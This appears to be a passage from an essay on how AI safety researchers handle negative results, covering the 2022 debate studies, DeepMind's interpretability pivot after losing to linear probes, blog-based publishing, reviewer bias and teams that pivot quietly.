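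Debate researchers had published unwelcome results before that. In 2022 Parrish and co-authors released two studies with human debaters, both with titles stating that debate does not help people answer hard reading questions. Samuel Bowman co-wrote both studies and Ethan Perez co-wrote one, and both later worked on the favourable study by Khan and colleagues. So at least two people kept working on the agenda after publishing its early failures.

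Job security may have made this easier. The DeepMind researchers report that they are free to pursue long-term goals as they think best, and they say they don't much care whether anyone calls them a mechanistic interpretability team. They could also move to probes and steering, which require many of the same skills. The same result might be much more damaging for a doctoral student or a small charity with a grant for one method. This is an inference, since none of these researchers describes losing or keeping a job over a baseline. An organisation can limit the damage by pursuing several agendas, so that it can survive the loss of one. FAR.AI, which hosted Nanda's talk, describes its own research as a portfolio of agendas.

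Publishing on blogs and forums also helps. DeepMind's team announced both its SAE results and its change of strategy in online posts, which needed no reviewer's approval. Anthropic's interpretability team uses its website in a similar way. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team shares some minor points because it is unlikely ever to write a paper about them, and it asks readers to treat the results like preliminary ones from a colleague at a lab meeting. Releasing a negative result this way takes little work, but nobody has to check the baselines before publication.

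The two negative debate studies of 2022 appeared at workshops, while the positive one of 2024 appeared at ICML, a leading conference. We would expect this if reviewers favour positive results. But three papers prove little, and the size of the 2024 study could also explain the difference, since Khan and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with over a thousand hours of human judging.

These researchers also have goals besides publishing. Nanda said in his talk that he does this work because he wants to do useful things that matter, and a method that loses to a linear probe does not serve that purpose. But people who believe their approach may prevent a disaster also have a strong reason to keep it funded through a year of poor results, and they may sincerely believe that the test is at fault when their method does badly.

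The public cases probably make safety teams look more candid than they are. A longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for his post and added that "most people pivot quietly". A team that drops an agenda without explanation leaves no record of the baseline that beat it, and other teams may keep hiring for the same approach.
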